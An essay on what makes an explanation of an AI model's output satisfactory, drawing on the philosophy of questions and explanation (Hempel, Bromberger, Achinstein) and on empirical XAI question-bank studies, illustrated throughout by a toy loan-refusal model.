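# What counts as a satisfactory explanation of an AI model's behaviour, and what makes two explanatory questions different

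## Explanations as answers to questions

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops methods for explaining why an AI system produced a particular output. Although the name is fairly recent, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace the work back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical system with a sizeable explanation component, and to neural network research in the 1990s. Demand for explanations has grown since then because lenders, hospitals, courts and employers now use models whose workings nobody can easily follow.

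The field still has no agreed definition of a good explanation. According to Martens and colleagues, in much of the research, researchers choose a measure of an input's importance and build an algorithm to compute it, without asking what the recipient of the explanation wanted to know. One starting point is the older idea that an explanation is an answer to a question, usually a "why" or "how" question. If that is right, judging an explanation requires knowing which question was asked and what would count as answering it. Logicians have worked on the general theory of questions since the 1920s, and philosophers of science have worked on why-questions since the 1940s.

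### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores its applicants by the formula

score = 2 × income + credit history − 3 × debt

and refuses anyone whose score falls below 0. The units do not matter. One applicant has an income of 3, a credit history of 2 and a debt of 4, so her score is 6 + 2 − 12 = −4, and the lender turns her down. She writes back: "Why was I refused?"

Real credit models are larger than this toy model, and the language models behind chatbots are larger by many orders of magnitude. But we can see every step of the toy model, so if it is still unclear what would explain the refusal, the model's complexity cannot be the reason.

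### Sentences, questions and acts of asking

Groenendijk and Stokhof, in *Questions*, separate several things that the word "question" covers in ordinary speech. An interrogative is a sentence, with a characteristic word order and a question mark. Asking is an act, typically done to get information from someone else. The question itself is the content of what the person asks, which an answer answers. The three usually occur together, but not always. An applicant can ask a question without using an interrogative by writing "Please tell me why you turned me down", and someone who mutters "Who needs banks?" has used an interrogative but isn't asking anything. People can also wonder about a question without ever asking it.

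Acts of asking also differ in what they request. According to *Questions* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Searle distinguished real questions, which request information, from exam questions, which request that the hearer display knowledge. The applicant is asking the lender a real question, but a regulator who already has the formula would be asking an exam question if she used the same sentence.

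The same interrogative sentence can express different questions. *Semantics of Questions* (Wiśniewski, 2015) gives the example "Who likes Mary?" One speaker may want the names of everyone who likes Mary, while another wants just one name. "John likes Mary" is enough for the second speaker but not for the first. "Only John likes Mary" gives the first speaker what she needs and the second more than she wanted. We therefore can't tell from the wording alone whether a reply is adequate.

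A direct answer supplies exactly the information a question calls for, but it can be false. "Jimmy Carter was the President of the USA in 1978" and "Gerald Ford was the President of the USA in 1978" are both direct answers to the question of who was President that year, though only the first is correct. Theorists disagree about whether some vaguer replies are answers. "Someone over three inches tall was the President of the USA in 1978" is true, and the philosopher David Braun counts it as a correct answer, but most theorists would deny that it answers the question. "The system refused you because of the information in your file" seems similarly uninformative.

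A presupposition of a question is anything that must be true for the question to have a true answer. Asking who the President was in 1978 presupposes that the country had exactly one President that year. A reply that denies a presupposition is a corrective answer. If someone asks whether there was a quorum at a meeting that never took place, "The meeting did not take place" is the right reply, even though it is neither a yes nor a no. The applicant's question presupposes that the lender refused her. If a clerk mislaid the form and nobody has decided anything yet, the honest reply is corrective, and a program built to return a "because" for every query cannot give it.

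### Explaining as deducing

None of this vocabulary settles what makes an answer to a why-question correct. The most influential attempt to do so is that of Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury column first dips and then climbs. It dips because the heat reaches the glass tube first, and the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. It climbs because the heat then reaches the mercury, which expands a good deal more than glass does. Hempel and Oppenheim sort the statements in this account into two kinds. Some describe particular conditions (there is a glass tube, it holds mercury, it is in hot water) and the others are general laws about how glass and mercury behave when heated. Together they entail that the column will drop and then rise. To explain a fact,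 on this view, is to deduce it:

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular conditions)
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
therefore E (the fact to be explained)

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The statement being explained must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws that the deduction needs, they must be testable by experiment or observation, at least in principle, and they must be true. If scientists accept an explanation on good evidence and later evidence overturns one of its premises, Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that the explanation was never correct, even if it had been reasonable to believe it.

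The account is attractive because it links explaining an event to expecting it. Someone who knows the conditions and the laws can see that the event was bound to happen, and could have predicted it. Hempel and Oppenheim hold that an explanation is fully adequate only if its premises, had they been available in time, could have been used to predict the event.

The loan case fits the pattern. The conditions are the applicant's three figures, the general statements are the formula and the cut-off, and the refusal follows by arithmetic. Calling the formula a "law" is slightly awkward, since the lender can rewrite it next week. But *Scientific Explanation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that philosophers have never agreed on what separates a law from a generalisation that just happens to be true, and the formula at least determines what would happen to people who have not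 applied yet.

The fit is too good, because running any deterministic program, of any size, amounts to deducing its output from its input and its code. If explaining took only deduction, a copy of a neural network's parameters (the numbers set by training) and a log of the arithmetic would explain everything the network does. Few people who want a chatbot's reply explained would accept that. Someone could defend the log as a good explanation that is just too long for a person to take in, but the next objection rules out this defence because it applies equally to two-line deductions.

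In 1966 the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger imagined a vertical utility pole, 40 feet high, with a taut 50-foot wire running from its top to a point on the ground 30 feet from its base. The pole's height follows from the other two lengths by Pythagoras' theorem, since 50² − 30² = 1,600 = 40². The deduction is valid and its premises are true, but the wire's length and position plainly don't explain why the pole is 40 feet high.

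A better-known version uses a shadow instead of the wire. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this seems to explain the shadow's length. One can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, the same angle and the same law, but this does not explain why the pole is that high. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate, Salmon traces the difference to causation, since the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

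The flagpole example has a counterpart in the loan model. An auditor who had lost the debt figure could calculate it from the score of −4, the income of 3 and the credit history of 2: 3 × debt = 6 + 2 + 4 = 12, so the debt is 4. The auditor could be completely confident in this figure, but the score does not explain why the applicant owes the money.

A deduction can also fail as an explanation because it includes an irrelevant premise. The standard philosophical example is a man who takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, he takes them, and so he does not become pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills are irrelevant to the outcome. Likewise, every applicant who applies on a Tuesday with a score below 0 is refused. If our applicant applied on a Tuesday, her refusal follows from that generalisation, and a letter could cite the day of the week without saying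 anything false, even though the day made no difference to the decision.

So a valid deduction from true premises can fail to explain, though it is less clear what to conclude from that. One option is to keep the idea that explaining shows an event was to be expected, and to add a further requirement. Bromberger does this by restricting the laws that may support an answer. A more radical option is to give up the idea that explanation is about expectation. Defenders of the deductive account did not want simply to require that the premises cite causes, because they had hoped to define causation by means of laws and not take it for granted. In practice, anyone checking an explanation of a model has to check more than whether the output follows from what the explanation cites.

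### What the applicant might be asking

Even if the lender is willing to tell the applicant anything she wants to know, it still has to work out what that is, because her question can be read in at least four ways.

She may be asking about the inputs, meaning which facts about her lowered the score. The answer is her debt, which took 12 points off a total that would otherwise have been 8. Or she may already know her own finances and be asking about the rule that turns figures like hers into a refusal. Then the lender should tell her that it subtracts three points for each unit of debt, adds two for each unit of income, and refuses everyone who scores below 0.

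She may respond to this answer by asking why debt counts for so much, which is perhaps what she meant all along. The training data explains that. Suppose the lender fitted the weights to its records of past loans, in which borrowers with large debts had often failed to repay. This explanation doesn't depend on anything about the applicant, and she could not have found it in the formula. Finally, she may be asking why the lender draws the line at 0, or why it lets a formula decide at all. Managers chose those policies, presumably based on how much bad debt the business could absorb, and inspecting the model won't reveal their reasons.

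All four answers can be true at once, and a lender that gives one has not given the others. Other answers are also possible. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". The first is about the model, and the second is about the applicant's prospects of repaying. A model can predict repayment well from figures that correlate with it but don't cause it, so even a fully accurate explanation of the model may not answer the second question. Each reading also contains more specific questions, depending on the alternative the applicant has in mind, such as a smaller loan or the approval her brother got.

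Existing explanation methods produce different kinds of answer to such a request. A feature attribution divides a model's output among its input features, here perhaps +6 for income, +2 for credit history and −12 for debt. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if the applicant's income had been 5 instead of 3, she would have scored exactly 0 and got her loan. Circuit analysis looks for the components of a neural network that carry out a particular part of its computation, and traces how they work together. A language model's stated reasons are the text it generates when asked to explain its output.

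### Two ways to specify explainability

Somebody who buys, builds or regulates an AI system may want to specify in advance what it must be able to explain. There are two broad views about how to do this.

One view starts with the users. Researchers interview them and collect their questions ("Why this result?", "What would change it?", "How reliable is it?") in a question bank. A system meets the requirement for explanation if it can answer those questions. This ties the requirement to what people want to know instead of what engineers find convenient to compute. Testers can check each question in turn, without waiting for philosophers to agree on what an explanation is. Different people can also have different lists, which matters if, as Martens and colleagues hold, the quality of an explanation depends on who receives it, for what purpose and in what setting. For example, a developer hunting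 for a bug and a customer with a refusal letter may want different explanations.

On the other view, a list of this kind settles little without a theory behind it. The entries are interrogatives, and "Why was I refused?" has already turned out to express at least four questions. A system could pass the test by always giving a true answer to one of them, and still not tell most applicants what they wanted to know. On this view, the specification needs an account of what makes two explanatory questions different, and a standard for when an answer to one of them is correct and when it is good. Miller (2018) gives this view some support in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He found that most work in the field relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He urged them to build on what philosophers and psychologists had already learned, and surveyed more than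 250 publications to show how much that was. But he also warns that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what is useful to lay users, which is a reason to ask the users.

Defenders of lists can say that an ambiguous entry just needs rewriting, for example by replacing "Why was I refused?" with "Which of my figures lowered my score the most?" They can add that the theorists have no finished theory to offer, and Wiśniewski concedes that there is no commonly accepted theory of questions. Defenders of theory can answer that whoever rewrites the entry already relies on some idea of how the old question differed from the new one. Unless she makes that idea explicit, they can argue, she cannot tell whether the new wording still hides two questions, or whether the system's reply fails to explain the result, just as a flagpole's height can be deduced from its shadow but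 not explained by it.

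## Catalogues of user questions

A question bank is a list of questions sorted into categories, with the explanation methods that could be used to answer each category. A product team goes through the bank with its users, or on their behalf, and decides which questions its system must be able to answer. Much of the later work starts from the XAI Question Bank, which Liao, Gruen and Miller put together at IBM and presented in *Questioning the AI* (2020).

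### From methods to questions

Liao and colleagues first used surveys of the technical literature to build a taxonomy of explanation methods: those that describe the whole model, explain a single prediction, show how the output changes when the input changes, or give examples. They then worked out which user questions each kind of method could answer. They took the categories How, Why, Why not and What if from an earlier taxonomy by Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who had collected people's questions about software that reacts to its surroundings. From the methods, they added two more: How to be that (what would have to change to get a different result) and How to still be this (what could change without altering the result). They also added Input, Output and Performance to cover facts about the training data, what the system produces and how well it works.

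Put to the lender who refused our applicant, the nine categories come out roughly like this:

| Category | A question for the lender | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What is the source of the training data? | A description of the data |
| Output | What kind of output does the system give? | A description of the output and its uses |
| Performance | How reliable are the predictions? | Accuracy figures, known limitations |
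| How | What is the system's overall logic? | The weights of the features across the whole model, or simple rules that approximate it |
| Why | Why did you refuse me? | The contribution of each of her figures, or the rule that she falls under |
| Why not | Why did you not approve me? | The features that would change the result, or a similar applicant who got a loan |
| What if | What if my debt were 3? | A display of how the prediction changes with that feature |
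| How to be that | What would get me the loan? | A small change that reverses the result |
| How to still be this | What could change and still leave me refused? | A rule that guarantees the present result |

The last three questions are easy to answer in the toy model. With a debt of 3 she would score −1 and still get no loan, with a debt of 2 she would get one, and with any income below 5 she would still be refused if nothing else changed. Real methods match the categories less neatly. A decision tree that approximates a whole model mainly addresses How, and it can also address Why, Why not and What if, but only for cases where the approximation holds.

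Liao and colleagues then took the draft to 20 designers and user-experience practitioners who worked on IBM's AI products, and interviewed each for 45 to 60 minutes. The interviewees recalled what their users had asked before going through the categories card by card, so the researchers collected some questions that the list had not suggested.

The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 46 (27%) didn't fit the categories. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of these because they didn't generalise to other AI products ("what is the summary of the article?"). They grouped the other 24 into five new entries, on topics such as how the system changes over time, what a technical term means, and what experience other people have had with the system.

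A question counted as covered if it belonged to a category, even if no method could answer it well. Why and Why not questions often ranked at the top. Users tended to ask them after a surprising result, when they wanted to know why what they expected had not happened. The designers complained that the available methods answered Why but not Why not. One designer, who worked on a sales prediction tool, had tried LIME, a popular feature attribution method. LIME could identify a garment's boot cut as the reason it would sell badly, but she also wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better. Many users who asked How questions only wanted to know the top features, or whether the model used a particular feature. Output questions were mostly about how to make the best use of the result, which has little to do with the algorithm.

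All of this comes second-hand from designers, who reported what users had asked. The designers all worked for the same company, and most of the products supported high-stakes decisions. Liao and colleagues acknowledge these limits and don't claim that the question bank is complete.

### From questions to a design

A year later Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the bank into a procedure with four steps:

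1. Designers ask users what they would want to know about the system, why they want to know it, and what a good answer would look like.
2. They sort the questions into categories and pick priorities, for instance by counting. Separately, they write down what users are trying to achieve by asking.
3. Designers and engineers look up each priority category in a guide that matches questions to methods and to software that implements them.
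4. The team builds a prototype, checks it against the users' aims, and revises it.

Their worked example is a system that predicts which patients are at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions. All nine asked Why questions, six asked how to lower a patient's risk (How to be that), five asked about the training data and four asked about performance.

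For the question "How to be that", the team chose a method that looks for the features whose change would most reduce the predicted risk. In the first prototype, these included past emergency visits and mood disorders. This may well have been a correct answer to the question as the bank words it, but the doctors wanted to know what to do next, and they couldn't change a patient's past visits. So the team stopped the method from suggesting features that doctors can't change, and linked many of the others to something they could order, such as a pneumonia vaccine or a stop-smoking programme.

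The team found the fault by checking the prototype against the users' aims, which it had recorded separately from their questions. Liao and colleagues stress that aims and questions do not match one to one. A doctor who asked "Why?" might be trying to understand the patient, choose a treatment, decide whether the patient needed more of the doctor's time, or judge whether to believe the prediction. The published case illustrates the procedure well but is weaker evidence that it works, because the company kept the final system and the last round of user research confidential.

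### Trying the bank on other people

The bank was still based on the technical literature and on designers' memories of what their users had asked. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, compared it with what people said while using an AI system. Twelve art historians each spent about 25 minutes searching museum collections with an image-retrieval tool and thinking aloud. Nobody prompted them to ask for explanations. Three of the researchers then independently matched the transcripts to the bank's 49 questions, marked anything that fitted none of them, and resolved their disagreements through discussion after each of four rounds.

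They found 11 questions that were missing from the bank. Two are about the interface (what can I do with this system, and what does this button do?), and they created a new category for these. Two are about settings that the user can change. Four are about the output: where an image comes from, what range of images the tool can return, how many it can return, and why it displays some before anyone has searched for anything. The other three are about how updates have affected the system, whether it learns from this particular user, and who is responsible for it.

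In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed people whom AI systems make decisions about and professionals who would work with such systems. The 24 participants, 12 for each of two systems, knew little or nothing about AI. One system was an algorithm for predicting Austrian job-seekers' chances of finding work, which never went into live use. The other was a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people at home. Participants had to vote on whether to adopt the system, and before voting they could question the researcher for half an hour. They came up with their own questions for the first 15 minutes, then also had a shortened version of the question bank for the next 15.

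The result is the XAI Novice Question Bank, which has four categories:

| Category | Questions asked | Examples of new entries |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 187 | What does this machine-learning concept mean? |
| System usage | 89 | How does the system fit into existing structures? How can people misuse it? What does it cost? |
| System context | 69 | What is the intention behind it? Who is responsible for it? What will follow from it? |
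| Data | 43 | Are the data correct, representative and safe? |

Schmude and colleagues mark which entries were already in the 2020 question bank, and none of the entries on usage or context were. About two in five questions (158 of 388) fell into these two categories. The most common questions in them were about practical operation (31), the organisation around the system, including ways to correct a mistake (28), how the deployment would proceed (19) and what it was for (18).

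The questions people asked depended heavily on the system. Of the 31 questions about which features the system considers, 28 concerned the employment algorithm, and of the 31 about practical operation, 30 concerned the wristband. The art historians and the Austrian participants also added different questions to the bank, except that both asked who is responsible and touched on how to operate the system.

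The question bank also influenced the results. Participants asked most of the questions about data, and many of those about specifications, only after reading it. It may have helped them ask about things they cared about but would not have thought of. But it also prompted 14 questions about its own vocabulary. One job-seeker read "What kind of data was the system trained on?" and did not understand "trained". The 187 questions on specifications are therefore poor evidence that laypeople care most about specifications.

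### Questions about plans

A list might be more complete if it covered only one kind of system. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, tried this for automated planning, in which software works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. They had 15 people watch animations of three plans: a family crossing a river, trucks and planes delivering packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. Participants wrote down their questions and rewatched the animations until they had no more questions to add.

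Krarup and colleagues sorted 151 of 168 user questions (89.9%) into seven forms, all of them local (about a particular decision) and contrastive ("why A rather than B?"). The most common form, with 75 questions, was "Why is action A used in the plan, rather than not being used?" Another 35 were about why the plan used one action rather than another specific action, and 17 were about why it left an action out. The remaining 24 of the 151 were about timing and order.

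With such a short list, a program can answer every form of question on it. The planner turns the question into a constraint, makes a new plan under that constraint, and displays it beside the original. In one example, a warehouse robot called Tom sets up a shelf about eight minutes into the plan, although a second robot, Jerry, doesn't need it until the end. A user might ask why Tom does this so early, rather than at least eight minutes later. When the planner forces the delay, Tom gets in Jerry's way and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later than in the original plan.

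The figure of 89.9% is less impressive than it looks, because the coders supplied much of the contrast. They counted every "what" or "how" question as non-contrastive. If a why-question mentioned no alternative, they took the alternative to be that the action did not happen. The figure is therefore the share of why-questions about the plan. Only the 35 questions in one category named another action that the participant had expected instead. For two of the three animations, the instructions allowed only questions about decisions or actions in the plan. That restriction doesn't explain the high share of why-questions, since 65 of the 67 questions about the unrestricted animation were also why-questions.

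The seven forms leave out 17 questions. Five were "how" questions, six were "what" questions, and six were "why" questions that Krarup and colleagues judged to be outside their scope, such as why a pink square in the animation had turned green. Questions that the forms leave out could easily be the majority in a different setting. Krarup and colleagues cite a study of people trying to assess an agent that played the video game StarCraft, in which over 70% of the questions were "what" questions, apparently because people were trying to find out hidden facts about the game.

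### Achinstein's theory and a score for explainability

The lists so far record what particular people asked or what particular methods could answer. In *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) wanted a list based on a philosophical theory, and chose Peter Achinstein's theory.

Achinstein holds that to explain is to say something with the intention of making a question understandable to somebody, by giving them knowledge of a correct answer. Philosophers of language call such acts illocutionary. Promising is another example, since the speaker's intention to commit herself makes her utterance a promise. If someone asks how you are, "I am fine" answers the question without explaining anything. It becomes more like an explanation if you add that you had been afraid of having COVID-19 and turned out not to have it.

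Achinstein gives no taxonomy of questions because he thinks what makes something understandable depends on the interests and background knowledge of the person asking. But he says a context can come with "instructions", which are rules that impose conditions on answers.

An intention is hard to program, so Sovrano and Vitali instead treat explaining as answering both the question asked and the unspoken questions that the listener needs answered. An explainer who knows nothing about the listener can only answer the most general questions, such as why, how, what, who, when and where, about each aspect of the subject. Sovrano and Vitali call these archetypal questions. They acknowledge that they are departing from Achinstein's definition here, and the departure is large, because he declined to provide a fixed set of questions for everybody.

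In *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021), Sovrano and Vitali use archetypal questions to give any text a degree of explainability. The user of the score first lists the aspects that need explaining, such as "heart" and "angina". A program splits the text into details, which are roughly clauses, and finds the details about each aspect. It then combines each aspect with each question word ("Why angina?", "What is angina?") and uses a language model to rate how pertinent each detail is to the resulting question. The rating is a measure of similarity between numerical representations of the question and of the detail in its context. The program discards near-duplicates and ratings below a threshold, and adds up the rest:

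P(a, q) = sum of the pertinence ratings of the details about aspect a, for question word q
R(q) = average of P(a, q) over all aspects
average degree of explainability = average of R(q) over all question words

A one-sentence text stating that angina occurs when part of the heart gets too little oxygen has an average score of 0.29 for a list of six aspects of heart disease. It scores 0.57 for both "why" and "how", and 0 for both "who" and "when". A sentence about getting an article into a journal scores 0. These scores are quite sensible.

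Sovrano and Vitali then scored two working systems, one for approving credit and one for predicting heart disease, with and without the output of an explanation method. With one of the two language models they tried, the credit system scored 1.52 with explanations and 0.46 without, and the heart system scored 1.49 and 0.53. They concede that comparing a system with explanations to one without is an easy test. The credit system without explanations also covered only 43% of the aspects on the list, compared with 100% with them, so measuring the amount of relevant text would probably have given the same ranking.

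The scores for individual question words are more worrying. The credit system's explanation, a short list of factors that would change the decision, scored 1.53 for "why", but also 1.46 for "where" and 1.41 for "whose", although such a list contains almost no information about either. With the other language model, "why" scored 0.64, lower than "when" (0.87) and "where" (0.73). The score seems to mostly reflect whether a text is on the right subject, and only slightly which question it answers. Sovrano and Vitali also assume that the information is correct. If the credit system named the wrong factors in similar sentences, its score would hardly change.

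There is some evidence that the general idea helps people. In Sovrano and Vitali's study for their paper on illocution, more than 60 participants used one of three tools for explaining the same two systems. The first tool presented everything at once. The second answered only "how" and "why" questions that the designers had fixed in advance. The third covered many more archetypal questions and also let users type their own. Sovrano and Vitali found that richer tools significantly improved effectiveness, which they define in terms of answering questions about the subject correctly. But any advantage of the third tool over the second could come from the extra archetypal questions or from letting people ask what they liked. To test the score itself, they drew on two user studies with more than 190 participants in total, and they report significant results consistent with their hypothesis that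 texts with higher scores explain more.

Sovrano and Vitali believe that their question words are general enough to frame any more specific question. Even if they are right, words this general don't capture distinctions that matter. All four readings of the applicant's "Why was I refused?" fall under the same archetype, "why".

### What lists do well, and what they leave open

A list of questions is good for finding out what users want to know. The hospital team learned that doctors cared about the training data, which it had not expected, and Schmude and colleagues learned that job-seekers and counsellors wanted to know what the employment algorithm was for. Work on attribution methods would not have revealed either. Lists also make omissions visible, since a team that has answers for Why questions and none for Performance questions can see the gap. A tester can also check each entry, unlike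 a requirement that a system be "transparent".

Problems arise when the tester has to decide which question an entry expresses. Sipos and colleagues had trouble telling some entries apart, and often matched a single remark by an art historian to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?". Similar sentences can also express different questions. One of Schmude and colleagues' participants asked for the sample size of the training data, while another asked whether the sample was large enough. A number fully answers the first participant's question, but the second participant also needs to know what the sample has to be large enough for.

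Liao and colleagues had the same problem when they built the original bank. They merged questions that had "the same intent" but different wording, so "how was the data created" and "where did the data come from" became one entry. That may have been right for a product team, but an auditor who suspects that somebody fabricated the data might want to keep the two questions separate, and the bank has no rule for deciding. Sipos and colleagues wrote a definition for every entry, which reduces the confusion. But writing each definition still means deciding where one question ends and another begins, and for why-questions that decision depends on the alternatives the asker has in mind.

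Lists also mostly do not specify what would answer each question. The novice bank includes "Is the system's deployment right?", but Schmude and colleagues list the information participants received for it as "None", because the answer depends on personal judgement. The factors in the first hospital prototype answered the bank's question but were no use to a doctor. In a later user study, Krarup and colleagues found that people who saw two plans side by side wanted a deeper account of why the plans differed. Pairing a question with a method shows a team what it could display, but does not provide a standard for judging whether the display is correct or good enough.

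Asking the users does not settle it either. Six participants in Schmude and colleagues' study rated their understanding lower after half an hour of answers to their own questions. One explained, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." She may well have learned more than the people whose ratings stayed the same.

As for completeness, every new group of users has added entries, and nobody has proposed a test for when to stop.

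Defenders of question banks can accept most of this. Liao and colleagues called the original bank "just a starting point" and invited practitioners to revise and expand it. They also argued that explanation should be interactive, because people ask follow-up questions until they understand. If the applicant gets an answer about her debt when she wanted to know about the lender's policy, she can say so, and neither side needs a theory of questions to clear up the misunderstanding.

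A user of Krarup and colleagues' planner may want to know why a pallet took so long to arrive. The seven forms can't express this question, but she can ask a series of simpler ones, each of which adds a constraint, until the planner produces the kind of plan she had in mind. She doesn't have to decide beforehand how long "too long" is.

I think this is the right way to use a list, but it works better for planning than for the refused loan. Each of the planner's replies is a new plan, which the program checks against the original model, and the user can stop whenever she is satisfied. A loan applicant who stops when she is satisfied may have accepted a false explanation. Nobody can put follow-up questions to a refusal letter or a checklist in a contract. Dialogue also requires the person asking to notice what is missing and put it into words. Several of Schmude and colleagues' participants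 said that they had not understood everything relevant about the system, but they could not say what information they lacked, even with the question bank in front of them.

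## Bromberger on not knowing why

Sylvain Bromberger, who devised the example of the pole and the wire, spent much of his career writing about people who know that they are missing something but can't say what. *An Approach to Explanation* (1965) describes what someone lacks when she needs an explanation. *Why-Questions* (1966) tries to define a correct answer to a why-question. He reprinted both papers, with some changes, in *On What We Know We Don't Know* (1992).

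### Explaining and telling

Bromberger begins with the verb "explain". Like "tell", it can take an indirect question as its object. A lender can tell an applicant, or explain to her, why it refused her. But not all telling is explaining. If you tell a visitor what time it is, it would be odd to say you explained it to him.

The difference depends on what the person asking already believes, as well as on the kind of question. Suppose a prisoner has tunnelled out of his cell, and the prison governor asks what he did with the dirt. If she just hasn't heard, a guard can tell her that he flushed it down the toilet. But suppose she has already ruled out the toilet, because that much dirt would have blocked the pipe within a day, and she can't think of anywhere else it could have gone. Then the guard has something to explain, and he needs to add that the prisoner dried the dirt, crushed it to powder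 and flushed a cupful at a time. The governor's question and its correct answer are the same in both cases, but in the second she has ruled out every answer she can think of.

### Two ways of being stuck

Bromberger distinguishes two ways of being stuck on a question. Someone is in a p-predicament with regard to a question if she believes that it has a right answer, but her other beliefs decisively rule out every answer she can think of. For example, she may be sure that there is a reason why a kettle hums shortly before the water boils, but can think of only two candidates, steam rushing out of the spout and the lid rattling. She rejects the first because there is hardly any steam yet, and the second because the hum continues when she holds the lid down.

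Someone is in a b-predicament if the question has a right answer but she is unable to think of it, whatever she believes. The kettle hums because steam bubbles form on the hot metal at the bottom, rise into cooler water and make a noise as they collapse. A person who has no idea that steam bubbles can collapse may be unable to think of this explanation, however willing she is to change her mind about the spout and the lid.

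A person can be in a p-predicament without being in a b-predicament. Imagine a detective who finds a man stabbed to death in a room bolted from the inside. The killer hid behind the door and slipped out after the servants broke it down. The detective thought of this at once but dismissed it because the butler swore that he had searched the room. His only obstacle is his false belief in the butler's story, so he will have his answer when he learns that the butler lied.

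The reverse is also possible. A man who is certain that the kettle hums because its metal stretches in the heat isn't puzzled, since he has an answer and no objection to it, but he may still be unable to conceive of the right answer.

A p-predicament requires only a belief that the question has a right answer, and that belief can be false. Suppose a clerk has mislaid our applicant's form and nobody has refused her. She may still believe that the lender turned her down and be unable to think why. Because her question has no right answer, she is in a p-predicament but not a b-predicament, which requires a right answer that she cannot think of.

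The two definitions together imply that someone in a p-predicament whose relevant beliefs are all true is also in a b-predicament. If she could think of the right answer, one of her beliefs would have to rule it out. True beliefs can't rule out a true answer, so she can't think of the right one. For example, an engineer might have a complete and accurate record of a neural network's arithmetic, read it without mistakes, and still find no acceptable answer to why the network produced a certain output. If there is a right answer, she is missing an idea that the record doesn't supply.

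People can usually tell when they are in a p-predicament, because they have rejected every answer they can think of, but someone in only a b-predicament can't tell. This may partly explain why the six participants in Schmude and colleagues' study rated their understanding lower after half an hour of answers. If the conversation cast doubt on a comfortable but mistaken idea of how the system worked, they would have become more puzzled without becoming more ignorant. Because a b-predicament can go unnoticed, a loan applicant can also be satisfied with a false explanation, as the man with the stretching kettle is.

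### What it takes to explain something to someone

After trying and rejecting simpler definitions, Bromberger arrives at a set of conditions for one person to have explained something to another. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. The question has a right answer.
2. The explainer is rational and knows that answer.
3. The explainer believes, or at least assumes, that the listener starts out in a p-predicament or a b-predicament with regard to the question.
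4. The explainer presents the facts that she thinks the listener must learn in order to know the right answer.
5. The explainer also gives whatever instruction she thinks is necessary to remove the cause of the predicament.
6. By the end, she has presented all of these facts and all of this instruction.

The fifth condition separates explaining from merely giving the right answer. The detective needs to hear that the butler lied, while the person with the kettle needs to learn how steam behaves in cool water. A lender that sends everybody the same letter can't adjust it to what each applicant needs to learn. "Your debt was too high" may be enough for an applicant who never thought of her debt as a reason for refusal. Another applicant may have dismissed that reason because her bank once told her that she owed no more than most people. She also needs to know why her debt could still be the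 reason, despite what her bank said.

Bromberger's conditions require the explainer to know the correct answer, so someone who passes on a plausible but false account of a model's output has not explained it, even if the listener is pleased. The conditions require nothing of the listener. She need not have been stuck, as long as the explainer assumed that she was, and she need not understand any better at the end. This fits how people talk, since a teacher can truthfully complain that she has explained long division three times and nobody has understood it. Someone writing a requirement for an AI system would probably want more, because a supplier could meet these conditions and leave every user confused.

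### Questions whose answers nobody can think of

Many logicians and linguists represent a question by the set of its possible answers. The best-known reason for this approach comes from the philosopher Charles Hamblin, who held that knowing a question amounts to knowing what would count as an answer to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which the linguist Lauri Karttunen uses only the true answers. The phrase "what John reads" then stands for a set containing, for each thing John reads, the proposition that he reads it. Sets of possible answers suit questions like "How high is the pole?" well. Anyone who understands this question can produce as many possible answers as she likes by putting different numbers in front of "feet".

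Bromberger objects that people can understand questions whose right answers they can't yet conceive. If a question were the set of its possible answers, understanding it would mean grasping that set, including the right answer. Someone in a b-predicament about the kettle can't think of the right answer, but she still understands the question. She can ask it, reject wrong answers to it, and perhaps recognise the right one when she hears it. So the question can't be the set of its possible answers.

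This argument is weaker than it looks, because we can grasp a set without being able to think of each of its members. Everyone who knows what a prime number is knows which set the primes form, although nobody has thought of them all. A defender of answer sets could likewise say that the answers to "Why does the kettle hum?" are all the statements of the form "The kettle hums because …", where any statement can fill the gap. The person with the kettle can grasp this rule even if she never thinks of collapsing bubbles.

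However, if any statement can fill the gap, all four readings of "Why was I refused?" have the same set of possible answers, so the set no longer shows which question the applicant is asking. If the defender narrows the set, say to statements about her figures, he needs an account of which statements belong in it, and he can't get one from what she is able to think of. Bromberger's argument shows that, for why-questions, somebody has to specify the set by a rule, and that the words of the interrogative don't provide one that is narrow enough. It doesn't prove that a question can't be a set.

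This applies to AI when the user lacks the concepts that an explanation would need. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network. During training, the network learns to respond to a pattern in people's monthly spending that neither bankers nor economists have a word for, and it rejects our applicant because of this pattern. She understands her question and can rule out some answers, since she knows, for instance, that she has never missed a payment. But she can't conceive of the right answer, and at first neither can the lender's staff.

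They could write to her that the reason was "irregular spending", the nearest ordinary phrase. She would understand that, but it might well be false, because her spending could be irregular without having the pattern the network responds to. To explain the refusal, someone would first have to identify the pattern and then teach it to her, perhaps by showing her accounts that have it beside others that don't.

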